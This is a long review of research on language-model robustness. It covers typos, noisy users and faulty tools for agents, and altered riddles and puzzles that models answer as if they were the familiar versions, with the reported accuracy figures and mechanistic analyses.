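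Scores fell mostly because the models more often added remarks, repeated the source sentence or answered in the wrong language, rather than because they translated worse. The automatic scoring penalised some of this behaviour. Models often translated correctly even when the instruction was as garbled as "Reaajaky fgo trormm", because the prompt was highly redundant. The names of the two languages and the sentence itself were still readable, which was enough to identify the task.

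### Legal and medical questions

People who go to court without a lawyer may give a chatbot a hurried, error-filled account of their case, but the legal questions used to test models are carefully edited. For this reason, Lou and Shin (2026) added typos to 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law exams, in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini with one typo for every two, three or four words.

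Typos generally lowered accuracy, though more typos did not always lower it further, and the ranking of the three models changed. The test had only 100 questions, so a few answers could change the ranking. GPT-4.1-nano began several replies with "Likely a typo", although the prompt asked only for the answer. Accuracy also fell when Lou and Shin surrounded the questions with descriptions of scenery, so irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when it has no typos.

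Medical results are more mixed. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT. The tasks were judging the sentiment of a text, classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about medical notes. They added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words. Performance changed by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons and fell by more than half in 15. Deleting words did the most harm, as one would expect, because a misspelled word still has some of its letters.

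A model can score better on corrupted text without recovering the original. The expected category for one abstract about gallbladder cancer was digestive diseases, but a model classified it as a tumour, which was also a reasonable answer. When typos corrupted "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model chose the expected category because the typos had hidden the words that led it to the other answer.

### Agents and faulty tools

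An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, often by questioning a user and calling tools such as databases. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models as agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The noisy users gave vague or contradictory instructions, added irrelevant details or changed the subject, but did not make typos. The noisy tools failed, returned incomplete results or supplied false information. A language model wrote the noise, following instructions tuned to disrupt OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving each task solvable. The results therefore describe harder conditions than agents typically face.

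The models lost 20.8% of their score on average. Faulty tools usually did more harm than noisy users. On τ²-Bench, a test of long conversations, GPT-5.2 with thinking on fell from 81% to 72% with noisy users and to 61% with faulty tools. The difference was much smaller on a second test, VitaBench, where GPT-5.2 fell from 53% to 45% with either problem.

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model can infer. General knowledge helps it guess what a vague request means, but not what a failed database search would have returned. Among the faults in users' requests, contradictions did the most damage and vagueness did little. The text supports both readings of a contradiction equally well, so the model has no good basis for choosing between them.

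### Why tasks and models differ

Redundancy explains part of the difference between tasks. In "wake me at sevn tomorow", several words point to an alarm, so a model can classify the request without recovering them all. To solve an arithmetic problem, it needs every quantity and every relation between them, and each usually appears only once. A mistake in an early step also affects the later ones.

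Scores also have less room to fall on yes-or-no questions than on questions that ask for a number. A model that understands nothing can still get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, but almost none of the others.

Clean accuracy does not predict robustness because it measures how well a model does a task when the prompt has no typos. Robustness also depends on how the tokenizer splits misspelled words and how often similar errors appeared in training. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the Phi models did badly because their training relied on synthetic and filtered text, which contains fewer mistakes. The model's margin on the clean question probably matters too, as it did for the reworded questions that Hu and colleagues studied.

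### One wrong character in every tenth word

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tried to find out what typos do inside a model and why some losses are so hard to reverse. They used three kinds of change:

- **Neighbouring keys.** They replaced a character with one next to it on the keyboard, as in "expkains" for "explains".
- **Swaps.** They exchanged two neighbouring characters, as in "meltde" for "melted".
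- **Fillers.** They added expressions such as "um" and "you know" without changing the original words.

The experiment corrupted 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, with one typo in each. Four open models each answered 1,000 questions from each of four tests, and the experiment was repeated with three random seeds. On clean questions from GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy was 84.5%.

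| Rate | Neighbouring keys | Swaps | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 83.6% |
| 10% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 46.1% | 33.8% | 84.2% |
| 30% | 19.1% | 16.3% | 84.0% |

Fillers made the prompts longer but hardly affected the answers. Typos in three out of ten words cut accuracy to less than a quarter of its original level.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning suffers most. Their figures support this for swaps but not clearly for neighbouring keys. The next table averages their results for the four models at a rate of 10%. The last two columns show how much of the models' accuracy above guessing survived. The other tests are BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (choosing between two solutions to a practical problem) and HellaSwag (choosing the best of four continuations).

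| Test | Guessing | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swaps | Kept above guessing: keys | Kept above guessing: swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 50% | 86% | 77% | 79% | 74% | 80% |
| PIQA | 50% | 80% | 63% | 63% | 45% | 45% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 62% | 48% | 47% | 63% | 59% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 69% | 56% | 44% | 81% | 65% |

With neighbouring-key typos, the models lost fewer points on arithmetic than on PIQA or HellaSwag, and after adjusting for guessing, arithmetic scores fell the least. Swaps were the only type of typo that lowered scores more on the arithmetic benchmark, GSM8K, than on the other benchmarks. On BoolQ, which had appeared robust, the four models averaged 56% with neighbouring-key typos in 30% of the words, not far above guessing.

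A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, showed the same pattern, losing 13 points on GSM8K from swaps at a rate of 10% but only one from neighbouring-key errors. Its score on a Chinese arithmetic test fell from 94% to 64% when Zhu and colleagues replaced characters with ones that have nearby code numbers. People do not type Chinese by code number, so this is a stress test rather than a simulation of real typing errors.

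### Thinking on and off

GPT-5.4 can answer directly or think at length first. Zhu and colleagues tested both settings on 100 questions from each test, with typos in 10% of the words. Without typos, accuracy was almost the same, at 90.8% with thinking off and 90.5% with it on. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-5.4 lost when the typos were added.

| Test | Neighbouring keys, thinking off | Neighbouring keys, thinking on | Swaps, thinking off | Swaps, thinking on |
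|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | gained 3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

On average, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with thinking on, but on PIQA it lost less. The samples are small. With swaps and thinking on, GPT-5.4 scored 73% on 100 GSM8K questions, which has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The result is a reason to doubt that extra reasoning removes the effect of typos, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning generally makes the effect worse.

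Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. Similarly, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models used as agents often treated noise as a clue and built an argument around it.

Writing out reasoning steps can be the better choice even when it makes the loss from corruption larger. When GPT-4o answered GSM8K questions directly, it scored 42% on clean text and 40% on text with swaps. When it wrote out its steps, it scored 90% and 70%. The loss grew from 2 points to 20, but the 70% it scored on text with swaps was still far above the 42% it scored on clean text without the steps.

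### Fragments that draw attention

Zhu and colleagues begin their explanation with token fragmentation, the splitting of a misspelled word into unusual pieces. They argue that these pieces attract attention that should go to other parts of the prompt. An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens it can use, so more for one token means less for the rest. They call the share that goes to damaged tokens the diversion ratio.

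With swaps in 30% of the words, the ratio was 17% in Llama 3.1 8B and 53% in Qwen3.5-9B. With fillers, it stayed below 2.5%. Some increase is inevitable because a more damaged prompt contains more damaged tokens, but the ratio was often higher than the damaged tokens' share of the prompt. In one arithmetic problem, typos increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the damaged tokens received 67% of the attention in a group of middle layers. Llama answered 4, a number copied from the question, instead of 14.

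The fragments still carry information about the intended words, so ignoring them removes evidence that the model needs. When Zhu and colleagues reduced Llama's attention to tokens with unusual hidden states, accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points.

### Restoring attention and content

Zhu and colleagues next separated what the tokens contain from how much attention they receive. They used activation patching to copy parts of a run on a clean question into a run on the same question with swaps in 10% of the words. One version copied the attention scores, so the model attended to roughly the right places but the tokens there were still damaged. Another copied the starting vectors of the clean tokens but kept the damaged attention pattern, and a third copied both the scores and the vectors.

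They measured the result as a share of the lost accuracy:

recovery = (accuracy after copying − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy)

A value of 100% means full recovery, and a negative value means copying made the answers worse. The table gives the results on 100 GSM8K questions per model.

| Copied from the clean run | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
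| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Copying attention alone clearly hurt every model except Mistral, where the result could be due to chance. Copying content alone clearly helped only Llama. Copying both clearly helped Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The Qwen figures are very uncertain because typos had lowered its score by only 14 points, so a few answers change the percentage a lot. In all four models, the effect of copying both was better than the sum of the two separate effects.

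Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and content depend on each other. Attention to the right position does not help if the word there is wrong, and the right word may not help if it gets too little attention. The experiment supports this, although the copying itself may have done some of the harm, because an attention pattern from one run does not naturally fit the vectors of another. Copying both attention and content unsurprisingly helps, since it comes close to giving the model the clean question, so the more informative result is that correcting attention alone makes matters worse.

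### When a typo hits a number

In Llama, attention shifted more on BoolQ than on GSM8K, but accuracy fell further on GSM8K. If diverted attention directly caused the wrong answers, accuracy should have fallen further on BoolQ. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked whether it mattered more which words had typos.

In 237 cases, one of the four open models had answered a clean GSM8K question correctly and was then given the same question with swaps in 10% of the words. The answer became wrong in 77% of the cases where a swap hit a numeral and in 33% of the cases where none did. Once numeral swaps were taken into account, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the diversion ratio clearly predicted whether the answer became wrong.

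The typos in this comparison fell at random. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues controlled their position. They used arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added, and put the typos either in the part needed for the solution or in an irrelevant passage of equal length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points with typos in the needed part and by 2.5 points with typos in the irrelevant part, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Attention moved towards the damaged tokens in both cases, so this shift did serious harm only when the damaged text was needed for the solution.

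They explain both results by redundancy, because a quantity usually appears only once in a problem.

### A different problem with a different answer

Some of these errors are arguably not failures. Suppose Sam has 48 apples and gives away 12, leaving 36. If swapping the digits turns 48 into 84, the problem still makes sense, but the answer becomes 72. A model that answers 72 has solved the problem it received, but the test counts only 36 as correct.

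As with the order for 40 chairs, the noisy-channel formula gives the highest probability to the number in the prompt, so 72 is the best answer any reader could give from the text alone. A model that answered 36 would be guessing or would have memorised the problem in training.

Sometimes the change leaves a clue. If a problem puts 32 pupils into eight equal groups and swapping the digits turns 32 into 23, the groups can no longer be equal, and a careful reader may suspect a mistake. The model could then ask about the problem or point it out, but a test that accepts only the original answer would give it no credit.

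Altered numbers may also explain why swaps are so harmful in arithmetic. Swaps hurt GPT-5.4 more than neighbouring-key typos did on GSM8K, but less on the other three tests, with thinking on or off. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Swapping two different digits often produces another ordinary number, while a neighbouring-key typo may put a letter beside the digits, making the mistake obvious. Researchers could test this explanation by counting the altered numbers in each condition and marking every answer against both the original problem and the altered one.

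The objection explains only some of the losses. A third of the answers became wrong even when no swap affected a numeral. Models in the multilingual typo study also did worse at mathematics, although its typos never changed a number. These are failures of recovery, because the prompts still contained the quantities needed for the answer. The 77% figure includes both such failures and correct answers to a different question, so it does not measure how badly models reason about damaged numbers.

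### Doubts about fragmentation

Zhu and colleagues argue that fragmentation, not the extra length of the prompt, causes the loss of accuracy. To separate the two, they tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 arithmetic problems with typos in 10% of the words and compared the results with those on clean problems padded to the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 69.4% on the original problems, 66.2% with padding and 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos. Swaps broke up the tokens just as much, but accuracy with them was 68.2%, higher than with padding.

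This support is weak because the two-point gap between padding and neighbouring-key typos amounts to ten questions, and the result for swaps goes in the opposite direction. The losses are also far smaller than in the main experiment, where the same model fell from 69.8% to 42.0% at the same rate of swaps. In the copying experiment, swaps lowered its score by 34 points. The experiments used different samples, and some used different prompts, so the exact size of any one loss is uncertain.

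A statistical analysis of 4,160 answers gives stronger support. Correct answers were more likely to become wrong when the prompt was more fragmented, even after allowing for the change in length. But the analysis combined damage rates from 5% to 30%, and more fragmented prompts also tended to have more wrong letters, so fragmentation may partly reflect total damage.

The clearest difficulty comes from a comparison of error types by Zhu and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions from each of two tests. They used typos, words that sound alike (as in speech-recognition errors), and characters that look alike (as in scanning errors). Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens divided by the number of tokens in the clean prompt.

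| Error at a rate of 10% | Fragmentation on GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% | 88% |
| Similar-sounding words | 0 | 93% | 91% |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.035 | 90% | 89% |
| Swaps | 0.048 | 79% | 89% |
| Similar-looking characters | 0.061 | 91% | 89% |

Replacing characters with similar-looking ones broke up tokens the most but did much less harm than swaps. At a rate of 20%, it raised fragmentation to 0.154, but accuracy was still 93%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these errors produce more familiar pieces, and conclude that fragmentation is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Another possible explanation is that swaps alter numbers. Swaps did no damage on BoolQ, where few answers depend on arithmetic, and did the most on GSM8K.

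The paper's account of numerals also conflicts with the idea that fragmentation is necessary for an error to harm the answer. According to the paper, a changed numeral is still a valid numeral and is too short to fragment, yet changes to numerals affected the answers most. Fragmentation probably makes many misspelled words harder to process, but a wrong number can ruin an answer without being fragmented.

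### Attempts at repair

Zhu and colleagues also tried to undo the damage with a spell-checker, a prompt that prepares the model for noisy text, and self-repair, in which the model corrects the prompt before answering it. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions per test, calculated from the recovery percentages they report. On clean versions of these questions, the model scored 83% on BoolQ and 81% on GSM8K.

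| Method | BoolQ, neighbouring keys | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, neighbouring keys | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 73% | 73% | 65% | 67% |
| Spell-checker | 76% | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Noise-aware prompt | 58% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Self-repair | 13% | 11% | 73% | 67% |

The spell-checker helped slightly with neighbouring-key typos but made results worse for swaps, because it sometimes chose the wrong word. The noise-aware prompt lowered accuracy in every case.

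Self-repair recovered half the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos in arithmetic problems. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, it reduced accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Guessing would give about 50%, so missing information alone cannot explain such a low score. The rewriting may also have obscured the request for a yes or no answer.

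When a stronger editor, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote the prompts, accuracy on BoolQ with neighbouring-key typos rose from 72% to 80%, about the same as on clean text. The rewriting made no difference in the other three conditions.

Zhu and colleagues then built a repair system that looked for rare words, improbable tokens and unusual fragmentation. It was fairly good at finding damaged words, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81. F1 is high only when a detector finds most of the damage and raises few false alarms. As with the probes that predicted failure from hidden states, detecting damage was easier than fixing it. The system restored the intended word 67% to 70% of the time. It did not clearly improve accuracy for any of the four models on either test, and in one case it clearly reduced accuracy.

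A wrong correction can be worse than the original typo because it replaces a visible error with fluent text, which hides the mistake from the model that answers the question.

When Zhu and colleagues gave the models the exact tokens of the clean words, accuracy necessarily returned to its original level because the models were then reading the clean prompt. The result shows what a repair system would need to recover, but a spell-checker cannot recover an altered number because it contains no misspelling. Zhu and colleagues therefore favour changes to tokenization and training over repairs to the prompt. Such changes may help with misspelled words, but they cannot help a model recover that Sam had 48 apples when the only number it receives is 84.

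## Unusual questions answered as if they were familiar ones

When a question is correct as written but resembles a better-known one, a model may answer the better-known one instead. This is the opposite of the mistake a model makes when it follows the text and uses 84 apples where the author meant 48.

Changing one word of the cowboy riddle changes its answer. If the cowboy leaves on Monday instead of Friday, the days add up without a horse named Friday. But every other word matches the famous riddle, so a model that relies on overall resemblance will still answer that the horse is named Friday.

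### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini and colleagues, who tested such riddles in 2026, kept each altered version close to the original in structure and length. Three of their 30 pairs, slightly shortened, show the range:

| Original riddle | Answer | Altered version | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each. How? | They are a grandfather, a father and a son | They catch four fish | They are four people |
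| What is the end of Christmas? | The letter S | When is the end of Christmas? | 25 December |
| Which door is safest: fire, an assassin, or a lion that hasn't eaten in three years? | The lion's, because it has starved | The first room is empty, and the lion hasn't eaten in three days | The first |

Each of the nine models answered every riddle ten times, with thinking mode off. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults each answered six riddles on paper. People did better on the altered versions (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%), while the models did better on the originals (84.9%) than on the altered versions (50.7%). When models failed on an altered riddle, 90.8% of the errors came from looking for a trick.

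Fascendini and colleagues accepted unexpected answers if they fitted the text, so harsh marking does not explain the models' low score. In the version they tested, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. A model got credit even for saying that the horse's name was Sunday, provided that the cowboy left on a Monday.

The comparison between people and models is uneven because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, while the models' training data often included it. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say "the horse" before noticing the word "Monday".

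Fascendini and colleagues tested what the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each original riddle and asking for the rest word for word.

| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Originals right | Altered versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
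| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

The better a model had memorised a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. For each standard deviation increase in how closely a model reproduced a riddle, the odds of a right answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. This is a correlation, but a general preference for trick answers would not explain why models did worse on altered versions of the riddles they had memorised best.

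However, memorising a riddle does not make the error unavoidable. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got 86% of the altered versions right, compared with 35% for Claude. By the study's estimates, Gemini looked for a trick in 3% of the altered versions and Claude in 78%. The study does not show what caused this difference.

### Puzzles that became easier

A model that fails an altered puzzle may be recalling the old solution, or it may be unable to solve the new one. To tell these explanations apart, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, started with 97 well-known puzzles and made small edits that left the answer obvious. For 64 of them, they also wrote a third version that moved the easy puzzle to a new setting, with different wording but the same logic.

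In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts keeps the same remainder when divided by three. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of three from the start. None of the differences between 13, 15 and 17 is a multiple of three, so the answer is no.

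The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon. The version in a new setting replaces the chameleons with supporters of three football clubs, two of which have the same number of supporters.

| Model | Original | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
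| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model tested did better when the easy puzzle no longer resembled the famous one. Familiarity therefore caused some of the errors, but not all, since GPT-4o still failed almost half of the puzzles in the new setting. The five-point gain for o3 amounts to about three puzzles. On the full set of 97, which people marked by hand, o3's accuracy fell from 87.6% on the originals to 74.2% on the easy versions.

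Checking only final answers can miss the influence of the old solution. o1 correctly answered yes to the altered chameleon puzzle, but it argued from remainders and never described the simple pairing. Malek and colleagues read the full solutions to the 97 easy puzzles and found wrong answers that copied the original solution almost exactly in 22 cases for o1, 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31 for GPT-4o. Some of these solutions did not mention that the puzzle had changed.

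*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, with numbers or conditions changed so that the old answer no longer worked. The best model, o3, solved 59.7% of the variants, and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. "Phantom recall" is the paper's term for confidently repeating a remembered solution that no longer fits.

Altered puzzles can be ambiguous, so some of these errors are debatable. In a familiar riddle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. One variant takes place on a hot, rainy day, and the dog crosses "without getting a single fur wet". Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote the ending to ask whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald. They made 43 open-ended variants more specific in this way and reworded any puzzle for which a model found a valid answer they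 had not intended.

They also tried forbidding the models to make assumptions or use outside knowledge. This raised the accuracy of five open models by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the best of them still solved only 56% of the variants.

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a variant in which the contestant should not switch, and several models still recommended switching.

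### Thinking before answering

Extended thinking gives a model more opportunity to notice that a question has changed, but also more opportunity to revert to the familiar version. The 2025 results seem to favour thinking. Malek and colleagues found that models that think before answering generally did better on the easy puzzles than those that do not. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found 48 variants that o3 solved and GPT-4o did not, and only three that GPT-4o solved and o3 did not. But o3 and GPT-4o are different models, so thinking may not account for the whole gap.

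A fairer comparison uses the same model with thinking switched on and off. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, using 80 questions derived from ten classic puzzles. They also had another model judge whether the early part of each response reflected the question's actual conditions.

| Model | Right, thinking off | Right, thinking on | Took in the conditions, thinking off | Took in the conditions, thinking on |
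|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 86% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 89% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 94% | 94% |

Thinking greatly reduced the accuracy of three of the models and made no difference to the fourth. The two Qwen models registered the altered conditions more often with thinking on but gave far fewer correct answers, so their errors mostly arose after they had registered the change. In one example, the question specified that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, so their number could not grow. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the growth in the famous Fibonacci rabbit problem.

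Cutting the thinking short helped on altered problems but hurt accuracy on the originals. Jang and colleagues also altered problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. When they stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens of thinking, its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on the altered problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the originals, so a user would need to know which kind of problem they have to choose the right setting.

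*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* gives some evidence in favour of written reasoning. It disguised classic probability problems without changing their structure, and the models that did worst were those that did not write out their steps. Recognising the old problem helps a model on that test, but on the altered rabbit question the model must avoid treating the problem as the old one, even though the wording is nearly the same.

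*TuringSpace* (2026) examined whether thinking models could use reasoning to correct a wrong initial belief while solving interactive visual puzzles. The models corrected themselves in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen had shown that they could no longer solve the puzzle. They often assumed that the puzzle followed the usual rules for its type, although nothing on the screen indicated this. This happened in 41% of the attempts with the shortest reasoning and 85% of those with the longest. Long reasoning often failed to remove these assumptions, but the figures do not show that it caused them, because difficult puzzles may cause both long reasoning and bad assumptions.

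### From "max" to "min"

A program that returns the largest value when the user asked for the smallest may run without an error message. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested for such mistakes with 50 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. They reversed a key word, for example by changing "max" to "min", and gave the result to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then added more reversals, up to ten per problem.

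They ran each program against the original problem's tests and counted a failure as a response to the edit, since a program that passed had solved the old problem. By this measure, the models responded to the edit in 54% of cases.

The measure is approximate. A program can fail the old tests because it is faulty, not because it solves the new problem, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits. The true rate of successful adaptation may therefore be lower than 54%. The measure can also undercount, because a reversed word does not always change what the program should do. When it doesn't, a correct program still passes the old tests.

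The function's name had a large influence on the results. It usually described the original task, and Ismailov and Asanova left it unchanged in half of the experiment. If a prompt asks for the minimum profit but provides a function called "maxProfit", the name conflicts with the request and suggests that the user may have meant "maximum". When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the names with a neutral word, the share of programs that still passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. Some programs therefore solved the old problem because of real evidence in the prompt, but about a third of all programs solved it even without that evidence.

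The same reliance on familiar tasks helped when the description was incomplete. As Ismailov and Asanova deleted more and more of the text but kept the function names, the models passed the original tests about 85% of the time on average. A model can use the familiar problem to fill in a deleted word, but if it does the same with a reversed word, it loses the new information that word supplied.

Reasoning versions of the models did no better. After the reversals, they passed the old tests slightly more often than the standard versions did, but the 1.6-point difference could be due to chance.

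Another of their edits replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones. One task was to count the stretches of "characters" between spaces, and the edit changed "characters" to terms such as "phonemes" (units of sound in speech). All six models still split the text at spaces. This is a sensible response, because replacing the word does not clearly change where a stretch begins or ends, but Ismailov and Asanova treat it as a failure to adapt.

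### Moses and the ark

People also answer familiar questions without noticing that a detail is wrong. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. People are more likely to miss the wrong word when it is close in meaning to the right one.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 50 new questions of this type for *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022). One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without comment, they asked it separately where the church was, and counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model answered correctly. Like the new settings used by Malek and colleagues, this check distinguishes overlooking a detail from lacking the knowledge to notice it.

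A late version of GPT-3 fell for 72% of the questions, compared with 64% for people. It identified the error in 18% of them, while ChatGPT did so in 74% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. Telling GPT-3 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised the share of errors it identified from 18% to 54%, so it could often find errors that it missed without that instruction.

Cai and colleagues reported much lower figures. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT flagged no more than 17% of wrong words in their study, and Vicuna, the other model they tested, flagged only about 2%. The two studies used different questions, versions and instructions, so the gap does not measure progress. The problem also appears in later models. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines questions that take false claims about politicians for granted.

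Semantic illusions differ from altered riddles in whether the question can be answered as written. The question about Moses has no direct answer, because he did not take any animals on the ark. The person asking probably meant Noah, so "two" answers the intended question, though it leaves the mistake uncorrected. The riddle about the cowboy who leaves on Monday does have a correct answer as written, and a model that gives the familiar reply misses it.

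Hagendorff and colleagues ask whether models should sometimes overlook small mistakes, as people do to keep a conversation flowing. They also point out that letting false statements pass can spread misinformation.

### Error or reasonable correction?

A model that gives the familiar answer to an altered question may not have taken the change into account, or it may have treated the question as a misquotation of the famous one. The second can be good reasoning under the noisy-channel formula, depending on how common the two questions are and how easily people confuse them.

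Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 1,000 people who try to ask the original cowboy riddle, one person deliberately asks the Monday version. If two of the 1,000 write "Monday" by mistake, then two out of every three people who send the Monday version meant to ask the original. If the mistake happens only once in 10,000 attempts, the figure drops to about one in eleven. In an experiment where researchers wrote every altered riddle on purpose, the figure is zero.

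The riddle's wording supports the idea that it was misquoted. Someone who arrives on Friday and stays three days obviously leaves on Monday, so there is little reason to ask how this is possible. The numbers in the chameleon puzzle are also easy to misremember. Other changes are much harder to explain as slips. One original riddle describes an echo, which speaks without a mouth, hears without ears and has no body. The altered version describes something with a mouth, ears and a body, so a user would have had to reverse three details by accident.

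Fascendini and colleagues consider the related objection that expecting a trick could be a rational inference, since most text that looks like a riddle contains one. They reply that, either way, the models fail to check whether the content requires a trick. This is a fair criticism of models that answer from the format alone, but a weaker one of a model that notices the Monday and concludes that the user made a mistake. The one-sentence explanations in their experiment give little information about which happened.

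Several tests could separate the two explanations:

| Test | If the model overlooks the change | If it supposes a misquotation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reasoning | It does not mention the altered detail | It mentions the detail and treats it as a mistake |
| State that the question contains no mistakes | Familiar answers remain common | Familiar answers become rare |
| Compare likely slips with unlikely ones of the same size | Little difference | Fewer familiar answers after unlikely slips |
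| Attribute the question to a hurried user or a careful examiner | Little difference | Fewer familiar answers for the examiner |

Jang and colleagues provide evidence on the first two. They found that reasoning models sometimes attributed unusual conditions to typos or translation mistakes, a pattern they call input distrust. In one case, a question stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typo and solved the puzzle anyway. Some models therefore do assume that the user made a mistake, but the assumption can be unreasonable. In this case, a user was very unlikely to have typed "not" by accident, because the sentence's only purpose was to rule out the puzzle.

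Jang and colleagues acknowledge that treating an odd condition as the user's mistake is not inherently wrong. To discourage it, they told Qwen3-32B, in three different wordings, that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions as given. Accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43% on the altered AIME problems, and from 31% to between 32% and 40% on a second set of altered mathematics problems. These improvements are uncertain because the samples were small, and some may have come from the reminder to follow instructions rather than the assurance that there were no typos. Most of the errors remained, so the model's tendency to assume typos probably explains only part of the problem.

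Jang and colleagues also found models that kept reinterpreting a clear condition or attended to only part of the instructions, so the two explanations are not the only ones. In wrong answers, the reasoning looked more like the solution to the original problem as it went on. A model can therefore take in the change, never suggest that it is a mistake, and still drift back to the familiar solution. The written reasoning is also an incomplete guide, because a model may be responding to a resemblance that it never mentions.

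The last two tests in the table would give better evidence because they don't depend on what a model writes about its own reasoning. The studies of altered riddles and puzzles did not vary how likely the slip was or who had supposedly written the question.

### Stating the assumption

Even a reasonable guess about what the user meant can be wrong, and the wording of the reply determines whether the user can tell. If a model answers the Monday riddle with "The horse's name is Friday", it has corrected the question without saying so, and if the user did mean Monday, the reply is also confidently wrong. The model could instead answer both versions and show how they differ, by saying that three days after Friday is Monday and that in the well-known version the cowboy leaves on Friday, which is his horse's name.

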